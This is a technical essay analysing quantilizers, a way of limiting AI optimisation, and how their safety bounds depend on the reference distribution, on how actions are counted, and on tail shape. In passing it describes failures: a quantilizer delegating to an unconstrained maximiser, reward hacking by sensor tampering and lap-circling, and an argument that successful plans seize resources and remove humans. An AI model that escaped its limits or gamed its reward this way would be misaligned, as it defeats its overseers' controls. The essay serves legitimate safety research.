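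Quantilal control, which Vanessa Kosoy developed in 2018, keeps the agent's ability to respond at each step but limits how often it reaches each situation. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s), which is zero or more. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let σ be the reference policy. If the average penalty under σ is at most 1, then

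Σ Z_π(s)P(s) ≤ max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where the maximum is over all states. The proof is the same as for the original guarantee, with time spent in states replacing the probabilities of actions. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. A quantilal policy is therefore one that maximises

Σ Z_π(s)R(s) − η·max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where η sets how much weight the penalty has. The limit on the penalty no longer grows exponentially with the number of choices.

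Suppose the state in the plant example records how many checks the agent has reached and how many it has skipped. The reference skips all six once in a million runs. If no ratio may exceed 10, the agent skips all six at most once in 100,000 runs, but it can still skip one check in every run.

This kind of control is also feasible to compute for small problems. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result assumes geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before.

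The guarantee requires the penalty to be a function of the current state and to add up over time in the same way as the reward. If the state doesn't record how many checks the agent has skipped, no penalty on states can represent the accident, so the guarantee does not cover it. Designers can include more history in the state, but a complete record of T yes-or-no choices has 2^T possible values. To keep the problem manageable, they have to know which parts of the history matter, which is difficult when they have not foreseen the harm.

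The choice of reference matters here too. A maximum-entropy reference treats the six checks as independent unless the designers add a constraint that links them. But human operators who have already skipped five checks might become nervous and skip the sixth only once in 10,000 times. A 0.1-quantilizer drawing from their behaviour would then skip the sixth at most once in 1,000 times after skipping the first five, even if it made each choice separately.

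However, a learned reference may get this probability wrong. If operators skip each of the first five checks 10% of the time, only one run in 100,000 shows what they do after skipping all five. The quantilizer would reach this situation in every run, and would then depend on the part of the model learned from the least data.

### Handing the task to a maximiser

A quantilizer might also escape its limits by building a maximiser and giving it the task. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor replies that a quantilizer will rarely delegate if delegation is "bizarre" under the reference distribution, even when a maximiser would achieve the highest expected utility.

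Under the original cap, if the actions that delegate to a maximiser have total reference probability d, the quantilizer delegates with probability at most d/q. If d is 1 in a billion and q = 0.01, that bound is 1 in 10 million. But if those actions score highest and d is at least q, the quantilizer always delegates.

A broad measure over programs makes the second case likely, because a program that searches for a good plan can be much shorter than the plan it finds. Suppose that specifying a maximiser takes 300 bits, while writing out a useful plan directly takes 1,000. A quantilizer needs q of about 2^(−1000) to have a good chance of choosing the plan. The maximiser has a probability of about 2^(−300), which is 2^700 times as large as that q. A maximum-entropy reference would need λc of about 485 for the maximiser to make it as rare as the plan. The designers would also have to recognise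 every program that builds a maximiser, including those that look like ordinary search tools.

With a learned reference, the answer depends on whose behaviour the model has learned. Doctors treating patients seldom build optimisers, so Taylor's reply works well for a reference learned from them. Programmers routinely run optimisation software and train models, so delegation would not be unusual under a reference learned from them, and the quantilizer might start a far more powerful optimiser than they usually do.

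Even when delegation is rare, its hidden harm includes everything the maximiser does afterwards. If d is one in a billion and delegation causes harm of 10^12, it adds 1,000 to the reference's mean harm and up to 100,000 to that of a 0.01-quantilizer. Repeated choices increase the risk. An agent with a 1-in-10-million chance of delegating at each choice would delegate, on average, once in 10 million choices, and from then on the maximiser could act without any of the quantilizer's limits.

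## What a known mean guarantees

The mean hidden cost of a reference distribution includes even the harm that a maximiser might do after delegation. If that mean is known to be μ, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most μ/q, whichever distribution with that mean it draws from. Maximising entropy can make the reference more useful, but it does not lower this bound.

Very large costs are rare if a sampler is built to have the exponential form, but they may not be rare under an unknown distribution that the designer only models as exponential.

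### How large a cost the mean allows

Suppose a cost c is never negative and has a mean of 1. Let x be 1 when c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The mean of x is the probability that c is at least 10. Since x is never larger than c/10, this probability is at most the mean of c/10, which is 0.1. The same argument works for any mean μ and any positive threshold t, so the probability of a cost of t or more is at most μ/t, which is Markov's inequality.

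In the example, x equals c/10 only when the cost is exactly 0 or exactly 10. A distribution therefore reaches the limit of 0.1 only if it puts probability 0.9 on a cost of 0 and 0.1 on a cost of 10. The exponential distribution with the same mean gives a cost of 10 or more a probability of about 0.000045, about 2,200 times smaller than the limit.

Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the two-point distribution, and the actions that cost 10 have the highest proxy utility. These actions make up exactly the top 10%, so the quantilizer always chooses one of them, and its expected cost is μ/q = 10. If the costs are exponential instead, the worst case is still that the costliest actions have the highest proxy utility, but the mean cost of the costliest 10% is only 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3.

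The table compares the two distributions for three values of q. Both have a mean of 1, and the two-point distribution's possible costs are 0 and 1/q.

| Fraction q | Chance of a cost of 1/q or more: exponential | Same chance: two-point | Quantilizer's worst expected cost: exponential | Same cost: two-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
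| 0.01 | 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.01 | 5.6 | 100 |

Designers who build a sampler with exponential costs can rely on the figure of 5.6 for the cost they stated, because they know the whole distribution of that cost. The distribution doesn't need high entropy for this. If every action in the reference cost exactly 1, the worst case would be 1. But if the designers know only that human traders' costs average 1, and model them with an exponential distribution, then 5.6 is a guess, and the true figure could be 18 times as large.

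### Why this is the relevant worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of decisions under uncertain probabilities. A planner considers the set of all distributions that fit a few known facts, called the "ambiguity set", and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers several ambiguity sets, including the Markov ambiguity set, for which the planner knows the mean and the range of possible values.

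It is impossible to check all these distributions one by one, so the theory uses duality. When the mean is fixed, this amounts to finding a straight line that is at or above the harm at every cost and as low as possible at the known mean. The line c/10 in the proof of Markov's inequality is such a line. The worst distribution puts its probability on 0 and 10, the costs where this line touches the harm.

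Even designers who know their reference distribution exactly are uncertain about its distribution of cost, because they do not know which actions do hidden harm. Each way of assigning hidden costs to the actions produces a different distribution of cost. Carey's condition that hidden losses average at most k under the demonstrations rules out only the distributions with a mean above k. A designer who chooses an exponential distribution from those that remain is assuming, without evidence, that very large hidden costs are extremely rare.

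The worst case also assumes that the most harmful actions score best, as the crash plan did in the trading example.

Further knowledge can improve the bound. If no action can cost more than 30, then neither can the quantilizer's choice. Knowing the variance also helps, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats this case under the name of the Chebyshev ambiguity set. For a quantilizer, let σ be the standard deviation of the cost under the reference. The density ratio has a mean of 1 and never exceeds 1/q, so its variance is at most 1/q − 1. The quantilizer's expected cost exceeds μ by the covariance between the density ratio and the cost, which cannot be larger than the product of their standard deviations. The expected cost is therefore at most

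μ + σ√(1/q − 1).

When μ and σ are both 1, as in the exponential distribution with mean 1, this bound is 4 at q = 0.1 and about 11 at q = 0.01, compared with 10 and 100 when designers know only the mean. But rare disasters affect the variance even more than the mean. An action with a cost of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.1 to the mean and about 100 to the variance, so designers who are unsure of the mean will usually be even less sure of the variance.

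### The worst case for a forecaster

Maximum entropy has a worst-case justification, but it concerns forecasting. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster assigns a probability to every outcome, knowing only the mean of the distribution from which Nature will draw. Nature then draws an outcome, and the forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that outcome, so the loss is larger for outcomes the forecaster thought unlikely. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss. It is also the distribution Nature can choose to hurt the forecaster most, because the lowest achievable expected loss is higher under it than under any other distribution with the same mean. Grünwald and Dawid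 trace this result back at least to Topsøe in 1979.

The proof is short when only the mean is fixed. The maximum-entropy forecast gives x a probability of e^(−λx)/Z, so its loss when x occurs is ln Z + λx. This loss is linear in x, so its average depends only on the mean of x. The maximum-entropy forecast for Jaynes's die therefore has an expected loss of 1.61 nats against any die that averages 4.5. Every other forecast has a higher expected loss against the maximum-entropy die, because the best forecast for any die is that die's own probabilities. A forecast that allows only 4s and 5s has an infinite loss if a 6 comes up.

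This is a good reason to maximise entropy in data compression, where the loss corresponds to the length of a message, and in some kinds of gambling. But the loss measures surprise, and a quantilizer's designers care about harm. If the forecast is exponential with mean 1, the forecaster's expected loss is 1 whether the true costs follow that distribution or take only the values 0 and 10 with the same mean, even though a cost of 10 or more is 2,200 times as likely in the second case.

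Grünwald and Dawid extend the theory to other kinds of loss. Each loss has its own entropy, and under suitable conditions the worst distribution is the one that maximises it. Shannon entropy identifies the worst case only for logarithmic loss. If a forecaster names a single number and the loss is the squared error, the entropy is the variance. The exponential distribution with mean 1 has a variance of 1, while the two-point distribution has a variance of 9, the largest possible for costs between 0 and 10 with that mean. The two-point distribution is also the worst if the loss is the harm done by a 0.1-quantilizer.

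Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticise maximum entropy, and they point out that preparing for the worst case has its own problems. It can make a designer give up much usefulness to avoid something very unlikely. A designer who has good evidence about the distribution of harm should use that evidence, but the exponential formula is not such evidence.

### Harms the constraint omits

So far we have assumed that the known mean covers all the harm. But in a maximum-entropy reference, designers fix the mean of their stated cost, which may omit some kinds of harm. The constraint shifts probability towards actions with a low stated cost, and the mean of an omitted harm is whatever results from choosing randomly among the listed actions with those shifted probabilities.

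That shift can increase harms that the stated cost omits. Suppose there are 100 trading plans, and the stated cost is 1 for the 50 that risk a large loss and 0 for the other 50. Five of the risky plans and 10 of the others also mislead clients, which the designers didn't think to include in the stated cost. A plan chosen uniformly at random has a 15% chance of misleading clients. If the designers fix the mean stated cost at 0.1, each risky plan has a probability of 0.002 and each of the others 0.018, so a plan drawn from the reference has a 19% chance of misleading clients. In general, as λ rises, the mean of the omitted harm falls at a rate equal to its covariance with the stated cost under the reference. If the covariance is negative, as it is here, fixing a lower mean stated cost increases the mean omitted harm.

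Random choice may still do very little harm, because most random actions achieve nothing. A random string of characters is almost never a valid trading order, let alone one that could cause a crash. Each omitted harm could therefore have a tiny mean over a long list of possible outputs.

But a quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility, which discards the ineffective ones. Suppose one random action in a billion completes the task, a third of those that complete it do serious harm, and all other actions do nothing. The reference then causes serious harm once in 3 billion choices. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is also very safe, but it completes the task at most once in 10 million choices. With q at one in a billion, it completes the task every time and does serious harm one time in three. The bound μ/q holds in both cases. The mean is low because almost all actions do nothing, so it gives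 little protection once q is small enough for the system to be useful.

The share of harmful actions among those that work is therefore more informative than the share among all actions. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from 2023, argues that this share is very high for extremely ambitious goals. The essay considers a plan drawn at random from all writable plans, weighted by length, given only that it would achieve a feat such as running a fast simulation of a whole human brain. It concludes that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Such a plan would need knowledge and capabilities that could also do much damage. It would also be more likely to succeed if it gathered resources and removed potential threats. Humans are potential threats, and they depend on resources the plan could use.

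The argument is speculative and concerns goals far beyond what people can now do. For a modest task such as making coffee, most plans that work are probably harmless. However, if the stated cost omits the danger, the essay's thought experiment closely resembles a quantilizer with a maximum-entropy reference over plans and a very small q. Such a quantilizer draws more or less at random from the plans that work.

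A reference based on competent people's behaviour is a better starting point because many of their actions succeed. If people complete a task half the time, and one success in a million does serious harm, a 0.1-quantilizer drawing from their behaviour does serious harm at most 5 times in a million.

### An observed average is not an expected value

Designers can calculate the mean of a stated cost from their sampler's probabilities. For human behaviour, or for harms that appear only when someone examines the actions, they have to estimate the mean from observations. People who use maximum entropy usually set the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, criticises this practice and finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. Other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities.

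Suppose designers watch traders for ten days and record no harm, so the observed average is 0. If they require the expected harm to be 0, the maximum-entropy distribution gives every harmful action a probability of zero, and the quantilizer's bound is 0 for every q. Ten days without recorded harm cannot justify this conclusion. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) points out that the precision of a measured average depends on the sample size, and that the standard method has no obvious way to account for this. Jaynes knew of the problem, and one of the three approaches he offered was to ignore it and treat the measured value as exact.

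*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* calls the rule completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory. The rule seems natural because we are used to distributions with a single sharp peak, where typical values lie close to the mean. Some models of random networks have distributions with two peaks, and the mean lies between them at a value that almost never occurs. Likewise, the two-point distribution of costs has a mean of 1, but no action costs 1.

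Some defenders of maximum entropy accept part of this criticism. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, insists that sample averages, unlike expected values, are data, and says that only a very large sample justifies replacing one with the other. He also notes that anyone with the individual observations can calculate the average of their squares, their cubes or any other function. The data alone give no reason to constrain one of these averages and ignore the rest. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, likewise separate the two kinds of information. They update probabilities with observations and restrict the prior with expected values.

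When there is good reason to think that a particular mean is relevant, Caticha leaves its value open and estimates λ from the data by Bayes' rule. If the prior for λ has density p(λ), the most probable λ corresponds to a mean equal to

observed average − (1/n) · d(ln p(λ))/dλ,

where n is the number of observations. With a prior proportional to e^(−λ), for example, the correction adds 1/n. Ten days without harm then give an estimated mean of 0.1 instead of 0. This is more sensible, but it still assumes that the costs have an exponential distribution, so it offers little protection against a rare disaster.

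### Auditing by sampling

*Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the average error of a trusted distribution. One method that works for any reference is to sample actions from it and have experts check them for harm, using a simulation if carrying them out would be dangerous.

Suppose auditors examine 3,000 independent samples from the reference and find no harm. If the reference puts probability r on harmful actions, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^3000, which is 5% when r is about 0.001. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that r is below about 0.001. More generally, n harmless samples give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence.

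For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the limit becomes 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so an audit that seems thorough could still allow harm in one choice out of ten. To lower the limit to 0.001 with the same q, auditors would need about 300,000 harmless samples.

Auditing a single task can take less expert work. The auditors can draw 3,000 samples, rank them by proxy utility and examine only the top 30. These are approximately draws from the 0.01-quantilizer, and if all 30 are harmless, the rate of harm is below about 0.095 with 95% confidence. This is almost the same limit with a hundredth of the expert work. However, it applies only to the proxy utility used in the ranking, whereas an audit of the whole reference covers every proxy utility that designers might use later.

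Both audits limit how often harm occurs, but not how severe it is. Suppose the reference has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an action that does 10,000 units of harm, and all its other actions are harmless. Its mean harm is 1, but 3,000 samples have a 74% chance of including no harmful action and so averaging 0. A 0.01-quantilizer could still have an expected harm of 100. If the auditors know that no harm can exceed some ceiling, their limit of 0.1 on the rate of harm also limits expected harm to a tenth of the ceiling. Without a ceiling, a sample with no harmful actions doesn't limit the mean, however large the sample is.

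The auditors must also recognise harm. If they notice only half of the harmful actions, the limit on the rate doubles. If they never notice a certain kind of harm, more samples will not reveal it.

An explicit maximum-entropy sampler is convenient to audit because it can supply as many independent samples as the auditors want. But if only one action in a billion completes the task, 3,000 samples will almost certainly include no successes, so the auditors will learn nothing about the actions a useful quantilizer would choose. By contrast, if people complete the task half the time, 3,000 samples of their behaviour will include about 1,500 successes.

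## How the actions are divided and counted

An audit can measure how often a maximum-entropy sampler produces harm, but that frequency depends partly on how the designers wrote the list of actions. Unless they assign weights, every entry counts equally, so splitting one action into several entries makes the sampler more likely to choose it.

Suppose a list has 999 harmless actions and one hazardous action, all with the same listed cost. The maximum-entropy reference gives each a probability of 0.001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the hazardous action at most 10% of the time. An engineer then replaces the hazardous entry with 100 variants that differ only in the second at which the agent sends an order. The list now has 1,099 entries, and the reference gives the variants a total probability of 100/1,099, or about 0.091. Dividing by q gives 9.1, which is useless as an upper bound because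 no probability exceeds 1. If the variants have the highest proxy utility, the quantilizer chooses one of them every time.

| How the designers write the list | Hazard's reference probability | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One entry per action | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Hazard split into 100 variants | 0.091 | None |
| Each harmless action split into 100 variants | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Every action split into 100 variants | 0.001 | 0.1 |

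The agent can do the same things in all four cases. Real lists contain many such duplicates, because adding an unused line to a program or changing one word in a plan creates a separate entry.

Splitting an action into variants can also offset its listed cost. An action of cost c has weight e^(−λc), so k variants have a total weight of ke^(−λc), the same as one action whose cost is lower by (ln k)/λ. With λ at 1.69, as in the earlier example with 100 actions, splitting an action into 100 variants has the same effect as reducing its cost by 2.7.

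If the hazard is itself the constrained cost, splitting the hazardous action into variants doesn't change its total probability. Suppose the hazardous action costs 1, the others cost 0, and the mean is fixed at 0.001. With one hazardous entry, λ is zero. With 100 variants, λ rises to ln 100, or about 4.6, and the variants share the same total probability of 0.001. The quantilizer's limit on the probability of the hazard therefore stays at 0.1.

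This keeps only the total fixed. Suppose two hazards both have a listed cost of 1, but one is actually far worse. Splitting the worse one into 99 variants raises its share of the total from 50% to 99%.

Designers can also correct the count directly by giving each of the 100 variants a weight of 1/100. They must first recognise that the entries are variants of one action, which is hardest when the action is a hazard that nobody has noticed.

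### Counting states instead of actions

Everitt and colleagues spread their quantilizer's probability over states because of two counterexamples. In one, a single action leads to a good state with a true reward just below 1. All the other actions lead to one corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Softmax, a common rule for random choice, is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution over actions. It gives each bad action at least as much probability as the good one. With 100 actions, it reaches the good state at most 1% of the time, however strong the tilt.

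A quantilizer over actions would also fail. The bad actions make up 99% of a uniform reference and have the best scores, so for any q up to 0.99 the agent always chooses one of them. A quantilizer over states has only two options that score well and picks each half the time, so the improvement in this example comes entirely from counting states instead of actions.

The other counterexample concerns policies, which are complete rules for choosing an action in each state. Suppose a house robot has 1,000 high-scoring policies. Ten earn their reward by cleaning, and the other 990 are different ways of walking to the shower that short-circuits the robot's sensor. Sampling uniformly among the 1,000 sends the robot to the shower 99% of the time.

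The repair uses the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. A state's contribution to the policy is this share multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of states supports a policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ divided by the number of states. For example, suppose a policy spends equal time in four states, two with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. Each rewarding state contributes 1/4, so the set of these two states supports the policy at level 1/2.

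The agent chooses non-overlapping sets of states, each supporting one policy, that together cover as many states as possible. It then draws a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that the state's set supports. The shower can now support only one policy, however many routes lead to it. If the shower is the only state in its set and the other sets contain 20 states in total, the robot heads for the shower one time in 21. Drawing states also favours policies that earn their reward in many states, and one corrupt state cannot spoil these policies.

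Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of its observed reward and choose from a large range of winning policies. Whether the quantilizer would usually win depends on how many policies of each kind are counted, because there may also be many ways to circle the lagoon.

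Their repair deals with this by counting states, but designers also have to decide what a state is. In the grid experiment a state was a pair of coordinates, so the definition was fairly clear. If the house robot also records the water temperature, one shower becomes many states. Everitt and colleagues leave infinite state spaces as an open problem.

### The same fault in models of human choice

The results of Ziebart's exponential formula also depend on how many trajectories the designers list. In the earlier example, drivers crossed 0.5 toll bridges on average, and the fitted distribution gave the two-bridge route a probability of 12%. Suppose the map lists that route ten times because there are ten ways through a car park along the way. Fitting the same average then raises the route's total probability to 19%. The weight on bridges changes from −0.83 to −1.79, so the drivers appear to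 dislike bridges about twice as much, although their driving has not changed.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, examine this fault in robotics, where the exponential formula is known as the Boltzmann model. If a person can pass an obstacle by one path on the left or an equally good one on the right, the model predicts that they go left half the time. Adding two similar paths on the right reduces the prediction to a quarter. Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

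P(τ) ∝ e^(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′),

where R is the reward and s measures how similar two trajectories are in features such as length or distance from the obstacle. If the three right-hand paths count as identical, each has its weight divided by three, and the prediction for the left returns to a half.

An online experiment tested this. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A separate group saw two extra good paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann model predicts 23% for this group, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The result clearly favours LESS, although only 37 people saw the larger set of paths. Those people also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

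The choice of alternatives also affects what is inferred about people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then inferred each person's preferences ten times, comparing the demonstration with a different random sample of possible movements each time. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10 to 100 movements. With 300 or more, they were equally consistent. But when the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

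Designers could use the same correction to set the weights in a maximum-entropy reference. It would work well on the hazard with 100 variants if the similarity measure recognised them as variants. But it could also make a hazard more likely. Suppose the 999 harmless actions fall into nine groups of 111 near-duplicates, and the single hazardous action resembles none of them. After the correction, each group has about the same total weight as the hazard, so the hazard's probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.1. Quantilizing at q = 0.01 then puts no useful limit on the probability of choosing the hazard. Discounting near-duplicates may help describe how people choose, but a designer often wants an action that resembles nothing else to be rare.

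The correction also depends on features selected in advance. Bobu and colleagues note that if some feature distinguishes all the options from one another, LESS makes much the same predictions as the Boltzmann model.

### Continuous actions

When actions vary continuously, there are no entries to count, and the reference depends on which variable the designers use. Suppose an agent must sell a large holding of shares and chooses only how long to take, from 1 to 10 hours. Selling in under 2 hours would crash the price, which nobody has listed as a cost. If the reference is uniform over the duration x, the chance of a crash is 1/9, or 11%. If it is uniform over the speed 1/x, which runs from 0.1 to 1 of the holding per hour, the chance is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double these chances, which limits crashes to 22% of the time in the first case but gives no useful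 limit in the second.

Jaynes's reply was the counting measure m(x), which he called an invariant measure. A change of variables multiplies p and m by the same factor, so p/m, the entropy and λ stay the same. The designers still have to choose m. If they know only the range of x, the maximum-entropy distribution is m itself, scaled to total 1. Jaynes therefore interpreted m as describing complete ignorance, and he regarded the lack of a rule for finding it as a shortcoming his theory had to overcome.

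His rule is to look for changes that leave the problem the same. Suppose two observers with clocks that run at different speeds estimate the rate of the same random process. One measures the rate as r, and the other as kr. If neither knows anything about the timescale, they have the same information, and so they should use the same probability density f. They should also give the same probability to the same physical range of rates, which requires

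f(r) = k f(kr) for every positive k.

Setting r = 1 gives f(k) = f(1)/k, so the density is proportional to 1/r and gives every doubling of the rate the same probability. It has the same form for durations as for speeds, so both descriptions of the share sale now give a crash probability of ln 2/ln 10, or about 30%.

The answer still depends on the range, because 1/r has an infinite total over all positive numbers and a sampler therefore needs limits. If the fastest possible sale takes 0.01 hours instead of 1, the chance of a crash rises to 77%. Statisticians can often combine such a density with data to get a proper distribution, but a designer choosing where to sample from has no such data.

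Jaynes also accepted that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a distribution until we specify which changes leave the problem the same. For an unknown probability of success θ, his argument gives a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is largest near 0 and 1. He thought a uniform density was more suitable for someone who already knows that both success and failure are possible.

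These arguments work well for a duration or a rate. Physicists also successfully use volume in the space of positions and momenta as a measure. It is much less clear what symmetry would determine the weights of trading plans. Changing the currency or renaming the companies leaves the trading problem the same, but these symmetries don't determine how much weight to give plans that provoke a crash.

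### Whether another rule would avoid the problem

*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* cites arguments by the philosopher of statistics Teddy Seidenfeld that maximum entropy has the same faults as the older principle of insufficient reason. That principle gives equal probabilities to possibilities that nobody has a reason to distinguish. But Halpern and Koller show in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that a better rule than maximum entropy is hard to find.

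They begin with an object we know nothing about. If the only question is whether it is colourful, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2. If the description instead records whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green, there are eight combinations. Seven of them include at least one colour, so the probability that the object is colourful becomes 7/8.

Adding information doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose we know that half of all birds fly. If the basic categories are "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", the probability is 2/3, because things that fly but are not birds no longer have a separate category.

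A rule is representation-independent if it gives the same answers under every change of description that preserves the logical relations between statements. Halpern and Koller prove that when the available information consists only of certainties, such a rule supports almost no conclusions beyond those that follow by logic. A simplified version of their argument uses three colours that exclude each other, red, blue and green, and calls an object "colourful" if it has one of them. Suppose the rule gives "colourful" a probability α between 0 and 1. We could equally have asked only whether the object is red, so "red" must also have probability α, as must "blue" and "green". The probability that the object is one of the three colours is then 3α. This must equal α, the probability of "colourful", which is possible only if α is zero.

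They also prove that no representation-independent rule can treat unrelated matters as independent by default. This default was part of the appeal of maximum entropy in the earlier example of two trading accounts, and Shore and Johnson made it an axiom.

Designers can have a limited form of invariance. Suppose a rule starts from a chosen distribution and, given new information, moves to the distribution that fits the information and has the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. Halpern and Koller show that the rule's answers stay the same under a change of description exactly when the starting distributions for the two descriptions agree. Maximum entropy starts from a uniform distribution, so its answers stay the same if every action splits into the same number of variants, as in the last row of the table above. If designers dislike how it behaves under other changes, the solution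 is to start from a different distribution or a set of distributions.

A set of references is useful when the designers are unsure how to count actions. If they cannot decide whether the hazard is one action or 100, they can keep both references and use the larger probability, 0.09. But if they admit every starting distribution that gives each action some probability, they are back to rules that let them conclude almost nothing.

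Halpern and Koller think that a choice of description carries information about its author's assumptions, and that conclusions need to stay the same only under reasonable changes of description. They acknowledge that two agents who have not yet observed anything might still reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree because their sensors divide the world differently. The same could happen to two teams that know the same facts about trading but write different lists of plans. Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information assign the same probabilities helps the teams only if they also agree on how to count the plans.

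### Lists without a limit

The number of actions matters even more when an action can be arbitrarily long. There are 2^n strings of n bits. If the cost of a string is its length, the normalising sum is

Z = Σ 2^n e^(−λn) = Σ (2e^(−λ))^n,

which is finite only if 2e^(−λ) is less than 1, so λ must exceed ln 2, or 0.693. Below this value, the number of strings grows faster than the penalty on each one. Above it, the length has a geometric distribution, and any mean length is possible. A mean of 100 bits, for example, requires λ to be about 0.703.

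If the number of actions grows faster than exponentially with cost, no λ makes the sum converge. Suppose a plan of cost k consists of k different tasks in some order, so there are k! plans of cost k. The sum is then Σ k!e^(−λk), and the term for cost k is ke^(−λ) times the term for cost k − 1. With λ = 5, the terms shrink until k is about 148 and then grow without limit. With a larger λ, the growth starts at a higher k. Entropy also has no maximum, because moving a probability of 1/K to the plans of cost K, spread evenly among them, adds about 1 to the mean cost but about ln K − 1 to the entropy, which grows without limit as K rises.

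As in the earlier counterexample, a solution exists if plans have a maximum length, but it depends on that maximum. Suppose no plan can have more than 1,000 tasks, and the designers fix the mean cost at 2. More than 99% of the time, the maximum-entropy reference does nothing, and about once in 500 draws it picks a plan with a cost close to 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could choose such plans 20% of the time, which is nearly the worst that the mean constraint allows. If the designers raise the limit to 2,000 tasks, the costly plans become about half as likely and twice as costly.

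### Whether a learned reference needs a count

Sampling from people's behaviour avoids much of this. If traders cause a crash once in a million trades, that frequency is the same whether the designers' records have one category for crashes or a hundred. Quantilizing does not introduce a dependence on the count either, because splitting an action into variants with the same proxy utility and the same total probability does not change how often the quantilizer chooses it. The dependence comes only from listing the actions and building the maximum-entropy reference.

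A model of behaviour must give some probability to actions missing from its data. A simple method, related to Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of times each listed action appears. Suppose the list has 1,000 actions, one of them a hazard that never appears in 10,000 recorded actions. The hazard's estimated probability is then 1/11,000, or 0.00009. Splitting the hazard into 100 separately listed variants raises their total probability to 100/11,099, or 0.009. At q = 0.01, the limit on the quantilizer's chance of choosing the hazard rises from about 0.009 to 0.9.

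With a million harmless records, the same split gives a limit of only about 0.01. More data gradually outweigh the effect of how the actions are counted, but in a maximum-entropy reference that effect remains unless the designers add a constraint or change the weights. A neural network's estimates for actions it has never seen may also depend on how the designers encode those actions, even though the network does not add one to each count.

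Designers must also decide what counts as one observation. Suppose 99 traders each make one trade a day and another trader makes 901. Drawing a trade at random picks one of the busy trader's trades 90% of the time, while drawing a trader first and then one of that person's trades does so 1% of the time. If only the busy trader takes dangerous risks, the two references built from the same records differ in mean hidden cost by a factor of 90.

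## Whether the tails are exponential

Even after designers settle how to count both actions and observations, the gain from selecting harder depends on how quickly very high scores become rare, and the risk depends on how quickly large errors and harms do. A maximum-entropy distribution with a fixed mean has an exponential tail, so anyone who uses it to model these quantities assumes that their large values become rare exponentially.

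### What selection buys

If proxy utility is exponential with mean 1, a quantilizer's average proxy utility is 1 + ln(1/q), by the same calculation as in the earlier examples. At q = 0.01, this is 5.6.

Suppose proxy utility has the same mean but follows a power law with exponent 2, so that the chance of exceeding x is 1/(4x²) for x ≥ 1/2. The top fraction q then starts at q^(−1/2)/2, and its average is twice that, q^(−1/2), which is 10 at q = 0.01.

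| Fraction q | Normal (mean 1, standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Power law (exponent 2, mean 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 5.9 | 14.8 | 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds 2.3 to the average utility under the exponential tail and multiplies it by 3.2 under the power law. The limit on hidden cost rises tenfold in both cases, so the best q depends on the tail. Suppose the reference's mean hidden cost is at most 0.01 and there are no hidden benefits. The guaranteed value is then the average utility minus 0.01/q, which peaks at 4.6 for the exponential tail, when q = 0.01, and at 25 for the power law, when q = 0.0004.

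Designers who choose q = 0.0004 because they expect a power law get an average utility of 8.8 if the tail is exponential, and they risk an expected cost of 25. The opposite mistake is milder, since q = 0.01 still guarantees a utility of at least 9 under the power law. Designers can guard against both mistakes by computing proxy utility for as many draws as they like. The top 0.04% of 100,000 draws contains 40 draws, and their average proxy utility would be about 9 if the tail is exponential and usually far more if it follows the power law.

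They cannot do the same for hidden cost. The bound μ/q holds for any cost distribution with a finite mean μ. If costs follow a power law with exponent α above 1, the worst expected cost is μq^(−1/α), which approaches μ/q as α falls towards 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

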